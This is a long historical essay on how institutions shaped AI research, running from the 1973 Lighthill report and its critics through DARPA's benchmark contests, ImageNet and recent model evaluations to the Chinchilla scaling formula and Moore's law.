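Lighthill's category B stood for both the "bridge" between automation and the study of the brain and "building robots". By a robot he meant any device or program that mimics human abilities without doing a useful job, such as a chess program. Researchers justified this work by what it might contribute to the other two categories, and Lighthill judged that it had contributed too little. Without a bridge, he did not see AI as a single field. He expected its parts to separate over the next 25 years and join engineering, psychology and biology.

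Lighthill admired one exception, a program by Terry Winograd at MIT that could discuss imaginary blocks on a table-top in ordinary English and carry out instructions to move them. But he pointed out that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been just enough for a slow conversation about a few blocks.

In a 1964 report to the council on computing research, Michie had drawn the field as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, research on the nervous system at the other, and a connecting bridge marked with a question mark. Agar thinks Lighthill's categories are so similar to Michie's that Lighthill must have taken them from him, directly or indirectly.

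Lighthill's categories also made it hard for category B to succeed. He put DENDRAL, a program that inferred chemical structures from laboratory data, in category A, and praised it as an excellent example of what detailed knowledge of a subject could achieve. If every program that finds a use moves to category A, category B will always consist of programs that have not found one. Even Martin Lam, a British civil servant who defended Lighthill, accepted that the classification "mapped only too well on to the judgements", in *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, part of a 1990 exchange that included Sparck Jones.

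### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill's main technical argument was that AI researchers had underestimated how fast the number of possibilities grows as a problem gets larger. Chess shows the difficulty. Suppose that a player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. A program that looks d moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, then has to consider

N = 35^d

lines of play. Looking two moves ahead means 1,225 lines, and looking eight ahead means more than two trillion. Faster computers help surprisingly little. Each extra move multiplies the work by 35, so a machine a thousand times as fast can look only about two moves further in the same time.

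Programmers had a partial answer called alpha-beta pruning, which Michie listed among the field's achievements in his reply. Once a program has found one good answer to a bad move, it need not examine the other answers. This never changes the program's choice of move. For even d, and if the program happens to examine the best moves first, the number of lines falls to

N = 2 × 35^(d/2) − 1

| Moves ahead | Lines without pruning | Lines with the best possible pruning |
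|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 2,449 |
| 6 | about 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | about 2.3 trillion | 3,001,249 |

At best, pruning lets a program look about twice as far ahead for the same effort. The search still grows exponentially with depth, and a general-purpose robot would face far more than 35 choices at each step.

Lighthill concluded that programs worked only when people gave them detailed knowledge of a narrow subject. A chess program could look a few moves ahead, but it scored the resulting positions with a formula its programmers wrote from human experience. He credited the programmers with whatever intelligence it showed, and rated the best programs at the level of an English county club player.

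John McCarthy, the American researcher who had given AI its name, replied in 1974 that the field had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start and that much of its work was finding ways to reduce it. He also disputed the report's account of chess, arguing that programs usually went wrong because they failed to examine a line of play, and only rarely because they misjudged the position at the end of one.

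### The replies

McCarthy's larger objection was that Lighthill's categories left out what McCarthy regarded as AI's main scientific activity, the study of problem-solving itself, whether by an animal, a person or a machine. For example, any chess player, human or machine, seems to need to look ahead. In a review that Agar quotes, McCarthy wrote that anyone who took Lighthill's scheme seriously would find that most AI researchers "lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately".

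In the *Lighthill Report*, Michie compared robots to wind tunnels, which aircraft engineers use to test theories. He argued that aerodynamics links aeroplanes to birds, not the building of wind tunnels. AI needed a similar theory of intelligence, though Michie admitted that this theory was still primitive. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, proposed that the B in Lighthill's category B should stand for "basic" research, with aims of its own. But he also wrote that much British work was about seven years behind the main American laboratories, which gave the council another reason to hesitate. He advised against spending a large sum such as £1 million at once, because Britain had too few good researchers to use it.

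The other two replies mostly supported Lighthill. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, called AI "a rather pernicious label" for a mix of activities, and thought it would be equally disastrous to cut off all its money or to give it privileged access. Christopher Longuet-Higgins worked at Edinburgh alongside Michie, yet he too thought that AI's main justification was what it could reveal about human thought. In his reply, he introduced the name "cognitive science" for such work.

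### Rivalries around Edinburgh

Departmental politics may have influenced Longuet-Higgins's answer. Bushell describes growing friction over administrative duties and access to computers in the department Longuet-Higgins shared with Michie, serious enough for the university to consider moving Longuet-Higgins's group out. The psychologist Richard Gregory, who had handled much of the routine administration, had left for Bristol in 1970.

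The sociologist James Fleck (1982), in *Development and Establishment in Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that other departments were also hostile to AI because of its concentration of talent, its "surfeit of publicity" and above all its emphasis on research, when they had heavy teaching loads. He described Michie's style as "rather swashbuckling", in a passage that Agar quotes, and noted that Michie had helped launch a company to sell the department's software. The company is some evidence against the idea that Edinburgh's AI was too remote from practical use.

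Lighthill seems to have known about the quarrels and approved of one result. In a letter of November 1982, which Agar found in Lighthill's papers, he wrote that the atmosphere his report created had let the university reorganise its AI research while "Michie moved to the sidelines". That is a striking success to claim for a general survey of a science, though the letter does not show that he set out to achieve it.

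### Whether the technical criticism was right

Whatever Lighthill's motives, the forecast in his report was right. He reported that most students of the subject thought it unrealistic to expect highly general systems, able to learn and to use a large store of knowledge, before the end of the century. Some scientists had written to him that machines might have all-purpose intelligence on a human scale in the 1980s, which did not happen. McCarthy lost a £250 bet that a chess program would do much better by 1978.

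A shortage of British money cannot explain why Britain failed to produce a general-purpose intelligence by 2000. Michie himself estimated that the American effort was at least twenty times the British one, and it failed to produce one too. This rough comparison suggests that the technical obstacle was real.

Lighthill was less accurate about how AI would progress. He thought handwriting recognition was completely out of reach, and that machines could learn to recognise words from many speakers only with a tiny vocabulary. By the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques, and shops sold dictation software with large vocabularies. Both depended heavily on learning from examples. Chess fitted his account better at first. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined enormous speed with a formula designed by people. But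 in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero reached a higher level by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. Today's language models are general-purpose systems of the kind Lighthill considered as remote as ever, though he had refused to speculate beyond 2000.

Lighthill was therefore about right for 25 years, which is a good record for a forecast but does not justify abandoning basic research. *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap* (McCarthy, 1990) describes a televised debate at the Royal Institution where McCarthy raised this point. He noted that physicists had studied turbulence, a problem in Lighthill's own field, for a century without fully understanding it. Lighthill replied that it was time to give up on turbulence. McCarthy was stunned, and was disappointed that the BBC cut the exchange, because it showed how readily Lighthill would give up on a science.

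### Did the report cause an AI winter?

The timing is the best evidence that the report changed British funding. In June 1972 the council's own committee recommended more money for machine intelligence. By February 1973, according to Michie, the council had ended support for Freddy, the Edinburgh robot, which could assemble a toy from a pile of parts. Between those dates Lighthill's report was circulating privately, and no new experiment had shown that the robot would fail. Michie adds that the collapse of funding drove trained researchers abroad, and that the most gifted were the most likely to leave.

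The field was small enough for one decision to do a lot of damage. By 1979 Edinburgh's Department of Artificial Intelligence had only four academic staff. Even in 1990, as Karen Sparck Jones pointed out, Cambridge had about 25 times as many graduate students in biology as in AI.

On the other hand, the reorganisation had created that department in 1974, and the department went on to teach one of the first undergraduate AI courses in the world. Lighthill claimed in 1982 that his report had helped Edinburgh's work to flourish. A department with four academic staff was hardly flourishing, but it had not closed. Bushell repeats the usual view that money for basic AI dried up quickly. The evidence is mainly a cancelled project, staff numbers and the memories of people who lost their jobs. Year-by-year grant figures would be a better test, particularly if they separated AI from the rest of computing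 and included work that researchers had relabelled to avoid the name.

The wider claim that Lighthill caused a winter for AI as a whole is much weaker. American funding for machine translation had collapsed after a critical review by the National Academy of Sciences in 1966, seven years before his report appeared. McCarthy blamed the Mansfield Amendment for pushing American AI towards short projects in the early 1970s, and he doubted that Lighthill had done much harm except to Britain's competitive position. Lam argued that AI was too large worldwide for the report to have been a self-fulfilling prophecy. Michie replied that this was no comfort to the British researchers. Both points hold, because a British council had little influence over whether AI succeeded but could ensure that less of the work happened in Britain.

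### The return of money

In October 1981 Japan's trade ministry presented plans for a Fifth Generation of computers at a conference in Tokyo. The ten-year project began in 1982 and aimed to build machines that would use many processors at once to reason from stored knowledge, and would eventually converse with people. Its engineers chose logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Much of the groundwork for this method came from Edinburgh, where Bernard Meltzer's Department of Computational Logic had survived alongside Michie's.

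Britain had sent a delegation to Tokyo, and the government soon set up a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom. The Alvey programme, which began in 1983, combined £200 million from the government with about £150 million from industry, mostly for chips, software and other computing. That year the Pentagon's research agency, by now called DARPA, announced Strategic Computing, on which it spent about $1 billion over ten years. The agency promised a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders. Its officials cited Japan when they asked Congress for money.

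The order of events suggests that rivalry was the main cause. British opinion changed quickly, too. In October 1982 Needham, who had sided with Lighthill nine years earlier, wrote a review for the council with the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer. Agar reports that they recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Lighthill still objected, complaining to the council's chairman about people who wanted AI to dabble in the neurosciences at the expense of British industry.

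But appeals to international rivalry had failed to win funding before. In 1972 Lighthill cited a new £40 million Japanese programme to automate factory assembly as an argument for applied work. Michie argued that Britain needed AI, and American computers, to compete with other countries, but the council did not give him what he wanted.

By 1982 AI also had a commercial use. Digital Equipment, the maker of the PDP-10, was using an "expert system" to work out which parts each customer's computer needed. Expert systems were programs built from rules that specialists had supplied. They were much closer to Lighthill's category A than to the robots of category B, and their success supported his view that success depended on detailed knowledge of a narrow subject. The new programmes favoured logic programming and expert systems because of earlier results, though rivalry probably explains the programmes'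 timing and size.

Lighthill's categories still affected how Britain spent its share. Michie recalls that the Alvey officials avoided the term "artificial intelligence" and invented "intelligent knowledge-based systems" instead. Research on planning and logic fitted under the new name, but machine learning was harder to include because its supporters had to appeal to the bridge between computing and psychology, which Lighthill had discredited.

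That omission mattered if Michie was right about why many expert systems disappointed. Their builders interviewed specialists and turned the answers into rules, but people often cannot explain their most practised skills. Programs that derived rules from examples of experts' decisions avoided this problem. Michie cited one built for Siemens with more than 30,000 rules, which he thought nobody could have assembled by interview. He had long championed machine learning and had reason to promote it, but its later success makes his complaint look stronger now than it did in 1990.

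By then the boom had ended in the United States as well. Market researchers had predicted $4 billion in annual AI sales by 1990, but the *Wall Street Journal* was reporting estimates of at most hundreds of millions. An industry newsletter announced an "AI winter". Lam pointed out the coincidence, as the American downturn had happened without a Lighthill report. McCarthy thought that some of Japan's goals for 1992 required conceptual advances that nobody could have scheduled "with any amount of money".

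## How benchmarks came to define progress

In 1985, while companies were still investing in expert systems, a DARPA official proposed that the agency set a test and fund the team with the best score, so that it could support AI research without having to trust the researchers. Researchers call such a test a benchmark, meaning a fixed task with a dataset and a score for ranking AI systems. Over the next 25 years benchmarks spread from speech recognition to almost every part of AI, and "progress" increasingly meant a higher score on one of them.

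Benchmarks complicate both sides of the argument about how institutions shape AI. A sponsor chooses what to measure and could have chosen something else, but it cannot decide which program will get the most answers right.

### The common task method

DARPA's procedure became known as the common task method. The sponsor picks a task narrow enough to score, such as transcribing recorded sentences. It collects recordings with correct transcripts and divides them into a training set and a test set. Every team gets the training set to use however it likes, but the sponsor hides the test set because a program that had seen the answers could memorise them. Each team then runs its program on the test recordings, and a neutral body counts everyone's errors in the same way. The teams then explain their methods to one another, so that the others can adopt the winner's methods before the next round.

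The usual score for speech is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

N is the number of words spoken, S the number the program gets wrong, D the number it leaves out and I the number it adds. If someone says "the ship leaves port at nine" and the program writes "the sheep leaves at nine", it has made one substitution and one deletion in six words, an error rate of 33%. Writing "a" for "the" counts as much as writing "sheep" for "ship", though it matters far less. The organisers knew the measure was crude, but teams with opposed theories of language could at least agree on the count.

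DARPA had reasons to want something as mechanical as the common task method. In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, compared the appeal of speech recognition to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and complained that the work produced no "simple, clear, sure knowledge". American funding for speech recognition largely disappeared from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s. The abstract of a 2011 talk at AAAS, the American science association, says the method began as "an attempt to ensure against fraud". According to *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019), no other sort of programme could have won funding in America at the time.

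The way DARPA used to judge AI research helps to explain the change. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) quotes an official history in which programme managers who lacked the expertise to assess the research judged it by "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness". Allen Sears, who had only a small budget for speech research, proposed the contests to see immediately what the money had bought. His colleague Charles Wayne organised the first one in 1987.

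Its two entrants were a team at Carnegie Mellon University, which used a symbolic program with rules about language, and the contractor BBN, which used a hidden Markov model. This model treats speech as a chain of hidden states, roughly the successive sounds of a word, each likely to produce certain acoustic signals. A program using this model estimates the probabilities from training recordings, then searches for the words most likely to have produced the signal it receives. More recordings improve its estimates, while a rule-based program improves only when someone writes better rules.

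BBN won narrowly, to general surprise. Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical method won decisively. The method dated from the 1960s, and one of BBN's scientists recalled that linguists had dismissed it as "dumb engineering". DARPA had not planned for the linguists to lose, though a linguist could fairly object to its decision to count correct words rather than, say, insights into how people understand speech.

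Many researchers disliked the contests at first. One told Mark Liberman, a linguist who had worked at Bell Laboratories, that it was "like being in first grade again". Liberman later noticed that the same people had begun testing their own programs as often as they could, because each small change brought an immediate score. He called the cycle addictive and compared it to gambling. Other fields copied the method, and companies began sponsoring contests of their own. By the 2010s, a paper usually needed a top score to get into a leading machine learning conference.

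### ImageNet

The most famous contest used ImageNet, a collection of photographs that academic researchers had assembled by 2009. About 1.3 million of them had labels. The researchers could afford the labeling because they hired people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, often paying them less than the minimum wage. In the contest, a program had five guesses to name the main object in each test picture, choosing from 1,000 categories.

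The winner of the ImageNet competition missed 28.2% of the pictures in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, missed 15.3%, while its closest rival missed 26.2%. AlexNet's entry used some extra training pictures, but without them it missed 16.4%, which would still have won easily.

Koch and Peterson describe the Toronto team's network as nearly identical in design to one that Yann LeCun built in 1989, but with 60 million adjustable parameters instead of about 10,000. The team could train a network that large because it used graphics cards, chips made for video games.

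Most computer vision researchers had built their careers on other methods and had good reason to look for a flaw in the result, but many of them switched to neural networks. The first argument about neural networks with several layers had stopped without a new result, while this one ended because of a result. It is hard to explain why many researchers accepted that result against their own interests without mentioning that the network worked.

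The organisers of the test still had some influence over which method won. Other methods could not make as much use of graphics cards or a large number of pictures. If the organisers had supplied a thousand pictures instead of a million, or given points for learning from few examples, a different method might have won.

### Did losing control help the field?

Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people, including the officials who introduced the contests, and analysed 90,000 papers published at 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018. They divide the history into three periods. Until 1987, generous funders let rival schools pursue their own ideas, and the field had no agreed way to tell which was ahead. From 1987 to 2011, benchmarks gave researchers a common measure, and several statistical methods remained competitive. From 2012 to 2021, deep learning, which uses neural networks with many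 layers, became dominant. They conclude that giving up control of their own agenda was largely why AI researchers went on to make their fastest progress.

In deep learning, engineers often got a system working before anyone could explain why it worked, which is close to the reverse of Vannevar Bush's advice and of the linear model. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), ended a 2020 paper by attributing the success of some variants to "divine benevolence". Protein structure is a similar case. Biologists had long held a contest to predict the shapes of proteins, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold effectively solved that task without explaining how proteins fold.

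Koch and Peterson's conclusion also contradicts a common view among sociologists of science that outside control harms research. Robert Merton and Pierre Bourdieu disagreed about much else, but both thought scientists must write mainly for other scientists. In AI, the Pentagon and later the technology companies chose the problems, and the field did better than it had when its own leaders chose them.

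The causal claim is the weak part of the argument. Computers also became vastly faster over those decades, and there was no second AI field for comparison that had the same computers but kept its independence. Some of what the winning methods relied on came from outside the contests. The San Diego group that published back-propagation in 1986 wanted to understand the mind, and graphics cards were not originally designed for AI. The contests were good at showing which of the available methods worked best, but researchers first had to develop those methods.

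By the early 2000s, neural networks had lost ground to support vector machines, which separate categories by the widest possible margin and were easier to train. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use this episode to argue that benchmarks put ideas whose value appears late at a hidden disadvantage. Switching to the better-scoring method made sense at the time, but it would have been a serious mistake for everyone to do so. From 2004, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research followed the older practice of funding people rather than benchmark scores, and supported a small group of researchers who kept working on neural networks. The group included Geoffrey Hinton, whose students built AlexNet.

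AI research became less varied after 2012. Koch and Peterson searched their collection of 90,000 papers for terms associated with five approaches and estimated how often researchers published on each. Papers on neural networks multiplied from 2013, while output on the other approaches stayed roughly level. Koch and Peterson call the result an "epistemic monoculture", in which one approach crowds out the others. "Crowds out" is a little strong, since the older approaches' share of papers fell mainly because neural network research grew.

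*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of their history, puts more weight on how benchmarks and deep learning supported each other. Large networks were unusually good at raising accuracy, which benchmarks measured. They were also so hard to interpret that reviewers had little to judge them by except their scores, which made benchmarks more important. Jasanoff's term co-production fits this loop well. But benchmarks appeared about 25 years before deep learning dominated the field, so deep learning cannot explain why DARPA adopted them.

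The harm done by the monoculture is harder to assess. François Chollet, a prominent critic of relying on ever-larger models, told Koch and Peterson that returns had been diminishing for years, and guessed that a ten-billion-dollar training run might produce a model 20% better. AI systems descended from this monoculture have nonetheless made substantial progress since then. The loss is whatever the neglected methods would have produced, perhaps systems that people could understand more easily, and nobody can measure that.

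### Who makes the datasets

Because researchers need a score that others recognise, they tend to use the same few datasets. In AIhub's interview *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Koch describes a study he published with three colleagues in 2021. They used records from a website that tracked AI papers and their datasets, covering about 130 research communities, each working on one kind of task. Datasets made by about a dozen of the roughly 400 institutions accounted for at least half of all dataset use in those papers.

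The concentration on a few datasets had been increasing since 2015. Researchers in most communities were making new datasets for their own tasks but preferred to borrow established ones from elsewhere, although language researchers borrowed less. Koch explains that good datasets can cost millions of dollars, and that an author who uses an obscure dataset may find it harder to convince reviewers, even if it suits the problem better.

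A few universities and companies, most of them in North America, therefore had a large influence on which problems counted. Koch notes that the study does not show that their choices distorted the science. Such distortion does happen. Developers who trained face recognition on mostly white and Asian faces produced systems that often misidentified Black people, and some police forces used them. But the supply of datasets would also be concentrated if a few were simply better than the rest. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change the dataset and see whether the ranking changes.

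### Why benchmarks work better than they should

Researchers have tried this, and the results favour benchmarks. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He accepts nearly every common complaint about them, including that they suit large companies, and is puzzled that they worked at all.

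Statistical theory gives a guarantee only under strict conditions. Suppose researchers fix k programs before anyone has seen the test, and the test has n questions drawn at random. Then, with at least 95% probability, every program's score will be within

√( ln(40k) / 2n )

of its true accuracy. With 10,000 questions, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points for one program and only 3.0 points for a million programs, so a single test can go a surprisingly long way. But the guarantee fails if researchers look at their scores, adjust their programs and try again, which is what they do all day. In principle, someone could climb a ranking by submitting random guesses and keeping whichever happened to score well.

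CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten categories, has 10,000 test images that anyone can download, and more than 15,000 papers have reported results on it. Its rankings still largely agree with those on ImageNet, although by the textbook such heavy reuse should have made them worthless. ImageNet's rankings, in turn, agree with those on many other datasets. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, making it as unlike ImageNet as they could in everything but size. When they trained the main networks of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, the networks ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures do not carry over, even between similar datasets. Hardt concludes that the useful product of a benchmark is the ranking.

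The ImageNot result is good evidence against the idea that the choice of images determines which program wins. But ImageNot matched ImageNet in size, and the programs compared were networks that had become known for their ImageNet results. We therefore can't infer much about how a different kind of method would have done with far less data, or under a score that counted something besides accuracy.

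Hardt also doubts that this stability has lasted into the age of language models. These models are trained on huge amounts of web text, so one may have seen more material resembling the test than another. He suggests giving every model the same practice on the task before testing it. Many newer benchmarks average results from dozens of tasks, and on some of these benchmarks, adding a weak model to the comparison can change how the top models rank. As models overtake the people who would grade them, researchers are also using models as graders, but these tend to favour their own answers.

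### What a single score hides

Accuracy was not always the only thing researchers reported. Early machine learning papers often included a "learning curve", a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which showed whether a method learned quickly or needed a mountain of data. Tables of top scores have mostly replaced these graphs. An invented example with three systems shows how much can disappear when only one number is left:

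| System | Right on a single try | Energy per question | Right on all four of four tries | Right at least once in four tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 2 watt-hours | 72% | over 99% |
| B | 90% | 5 watt-hours | 90% | 90% |
| C | 85% | 0.2 watt-hours | 81% | 89% |

System A has a 92% chance of getting any question right, independently on each try, so its chance of four correct answers in a row is 0.92⁴, or about 72%. System B always gets the same 90 of 100 questions right and the other ten wrong. System C is always right on 80 questions, right half the time on ten, and always wrong on the other ten.

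A is the most accurate, C uses the least energy and B is the most consistent. A benchmark that reported only accuracy would rank A first, which would be correct for some purposes. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs can let A try four times and keep the answer that passes. A bank that wants to process payments unsupervised should prefer B, because it can find B's ten failures once and work around them.

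### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of consistency in 18 current models. The exam, built at Google, has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, which test the same skill at the same difficulty with different details. Each model answered each question six times.

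If a model gets c of its six answers right, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Six correct answers give 1, five give 1/3 and four give 1/15. The score for a family is the product of the scores for its four questions, so one slip in 24 answers cuts it to a third.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on this stricter measure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailed it by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 on the stricter measure. The second comparison is much more useful to someone deciding whether to let a model work unsupervised. Yet the 18 models rank almost the same on both measures, with only two neighbouring pairs swapping places. Real models therefore differ less in kind than the invented systems A, B and C, and these results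 support Hardt's view that rankings are more stable than scores.

A table of benchmark scores doesn't show how much reasoning a model used. At its highest setting, Google's Gemini 4 Neon produced an average of 9,852 tokens (fragments of text) of reasoning per answer, over twelve times the 787 it produced at its lowest, with no meaningful difference in reliability.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong, so the exam concentrates on weak spots and does not measure how often models fail in ordinary use. The comparison with people is also more favorable to the models than the exam's name suggests. Four people tried one question from each family, and they answered 90.8% of the questions that stayed in the exam correctly. A person with that accuracy whose slips were random would get all four questions in a family right only about 68%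 of the time, even with a single try at each. But visual mistakes made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, while people did best on the visual questions.

Google had an interest in the result of its own test, and one of its models graded the answers, but OpenAI's models took the top two places. A rival's model checked the answers marked as failures and disagreed with only about 3% of those grades.

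### Benchmarks as advertising

Developers don't have to include such tests in their announcements. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 major developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. For each benchmark, they compared the ability the developer claimed it showed with what its creators claimed it measured, and sorted the results into a common set of categories.

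About 146 of the benchmarks (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. A few, such as GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, were widely shared. Different developers sometimes cited the same benchmark as evidence of different abilities. The second most popular category was "general knowledge application", a vague label for tests that mostly cover science and mathematics. Their authors often presented the results as progress towards artificial general intelligence. Baack and colleagues conclude that the highlighted benchmarks work more as "flexible narrative devices" than as measuring instruments.

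The counts show that a reader cannot compare most releases using the companies' own announcements. They do not by themselves show cherry-picking, because a company that sells a coding tool has good reason to report unusual coding tests. It would be stronger evidence if companies consistently ranked higher on the tests they chose than on tests that outsiders ran on every company's models. In Wayne's speech contests, by contrast, the sponsor chose the test and the contestants had to accept it. Companies now use benchmarks in accounts of their own work, although DARPA introduced benchmarks because it did not trust researchers' accounts of theirs.

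### The habit of extrapolation

A long run of rising scores also affects what people expect. *State-of-the-Art* (Campolo, 2025) argues that benchmarks reduce disputes in the field by replacing arguments about theory with small, regular improvements, and that people who work this way learn to expect next year's gains to resemble this year's. When scores approach the maximum, researchers write a harder test and scores start rising again, so the expectation survives even though the old test is no longer informative. Campolo thinks this makes the field oddly conservative, because it imagines the future as more of the present.

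He offers this as a hypothesis and has no survey of what researchers expect. It suggests how a benchmark could feed a self-fulfilling expectation, if investors fund the next model because scores have been rising. But the ImageNet results show that extrapolating from such trends can be unreliable. Extending the trend in winning error rates from 2010 and 2011 would have predicted about 23% for 2012. AlexNet's error rate that year was far lower, while its closest rival's was higher than predicted.

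## Scaling, computing power and the move of research into companies

Extrapolation looked safer after 2020, when researchers at OpenAI reported that language models' errors fall along a smooth curve as the models grow. Companies have since spent hundreds of billions of dollars on scaling, which means improving AI models by using more computing power, data and parameters. People use "scaling" both for the measured relationship between the resources that go into a model and how well it predicts text, and for the plan to keep buying chips. The relationship would hold even if companies stopped buying them.

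### The Chinchilla formula

A language model learns to predict the next token in a text. It gives every possible token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln p over many tokens, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave that token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, but people do not write predictably enough for that.

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted their losses to a formula:

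L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. A and B set the size of these losses, while the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The five constants don't come from theory, so the group chose the values that best matched its training runs: E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849.

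The group then built a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text. For a model of that size, the formula gives

L = 1.6934 + 0.0852 + 0.1423 = 1.9209

If both parameters and data grow tenfold, it gives

L = 1.6934 + 0.0390 + 0.0738 = 1.8062

Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so the larger model needs a hundred times as much computing. Its loss is 6% lower, and the typical probability it gives to the correct next token (the geometric mean) rises from 14.6% to 16.4%. The avoidable part of the loss has halved, though these gains look small next to the extra computing, and the formula does not measure what that halving is worth.

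The constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph. The original fit matched these points badly, and its margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of the original paper's lead researchers confirmed that the errors arose because the fitting program had stopped too early. With the corrected constants, the predicted loss falls from 1.974 to 1.886. The original formula predicted a loss of 1.806 for the larger model. This is below the new estimate of E, 1.817, so no model of this kind should be able to reach it, though the estimate of E is uncertain by about 0.03.

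Hoffmann and colleagues' practical advice survived the correction. They had recommended increasing parameters and data in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, and two of their three methods did not depend on the faulty fit. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out the algebra. For a computing budget C, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is proportional to

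C^((α − β)/(α + β))

Since α and β are nearly equal, the exponent is close to zero and the best ratio hardly changes as budgets grow.

The formula is therefore a summary of one family of models trained on one kind of text, not a law of nature. It becomes less accurate the further it is extended. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that when the formula was fitted to small training runs and used to predict the losses of larger ones, its errors grew as the gap in computing power widened. But the downward slope is a property of the models, not something investors created.

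### Following the wrong law

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had advised anyone with ten times more computing power to make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times more text. Developers followed that advice. Over the next two years they built models with 175 billion, 280 billion and 530 billion parameters, and trained nearly all of them on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that these models were far too large for the amount of text. They attributed the error in the 2020 advice partly to how Kaplan's group had scheduled its training runs and partly to the small size of its models.

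DeepMind tested the new advice by training Chinchilla with the same computing budget as its own Gopher, a model four times the size. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks. It also beat the 530-billion-parameter model, which had used nearly 50% more computing by the 6ND rule. Expectations about AI therefore don't come true simply because companies act on them. Companies spent money building large models on the basis of a forecast, and a smaller model still did better, although the forecast did determine which models existed for two years.

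The corrected formula still omits the cost of running a model after training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for someone who wants the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company with millions of customers also pays each time the model answers, and a smaller model costs less to run. By Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a model half the size of Chinchilla would reach the same loss if trained on about 3.6 trillion tokens. Training would take 30% more computing, but each answer would take half as much. To reduce running costs, many companies now train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

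D counts tokens regardless of their quality or who owns them. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Developers could also run out of high-quality human text between 2026 and 2032, according to an estimate cited in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from the university's institute for human-centred AI. The report finds no definitive evidence that text written by AI can fully replace human text in the first and largest stage of training.

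The formula also does not predict abilities. Loss is an average over every kind of text, so a small fall could come from slightly better guesses everywhere or from a large improvement at algebra. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026), a commentary on a later paper by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3, which with 8 billion parameters outperformed the 180-billion-parameter Falcon. Meta trained its model on about four times as much text but used only about a fifth of the computing. Better data and methods must account for much of the difference in performance.

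### Moore's law as a timetable

For chipmakers, Moore's law had been a similar mixture of measurement and plan for decades. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the most profitable number of components on a chip had doubled about every year since 1959. According to *Moore's Regula*, a chapter in a companion to the philosophy of technology, he expected this to continue for ten years. The doubling continued for about half a century, although Moore lengthened the doubling time to two years in 1975. Critics have objected that a law whose terms keep changing is hard to refute.

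Moore later co-founded Intel, which could not meet his forecast on its own. Smaller components need new materials and manufacturing equipment, which other firms must develop years ahead. Those firms have to time their work carefully, because they have no customers if they are ready too early and delay everyone else if they are late. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) describes how Moore and his closest associates promoted Moore's law throughout the industry for this reason, and set up national and international roadmaps. With a shared timetable, each firm could invest expecting the others to be ready. Paul van Gerven, in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, quotes Moore as saying that the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

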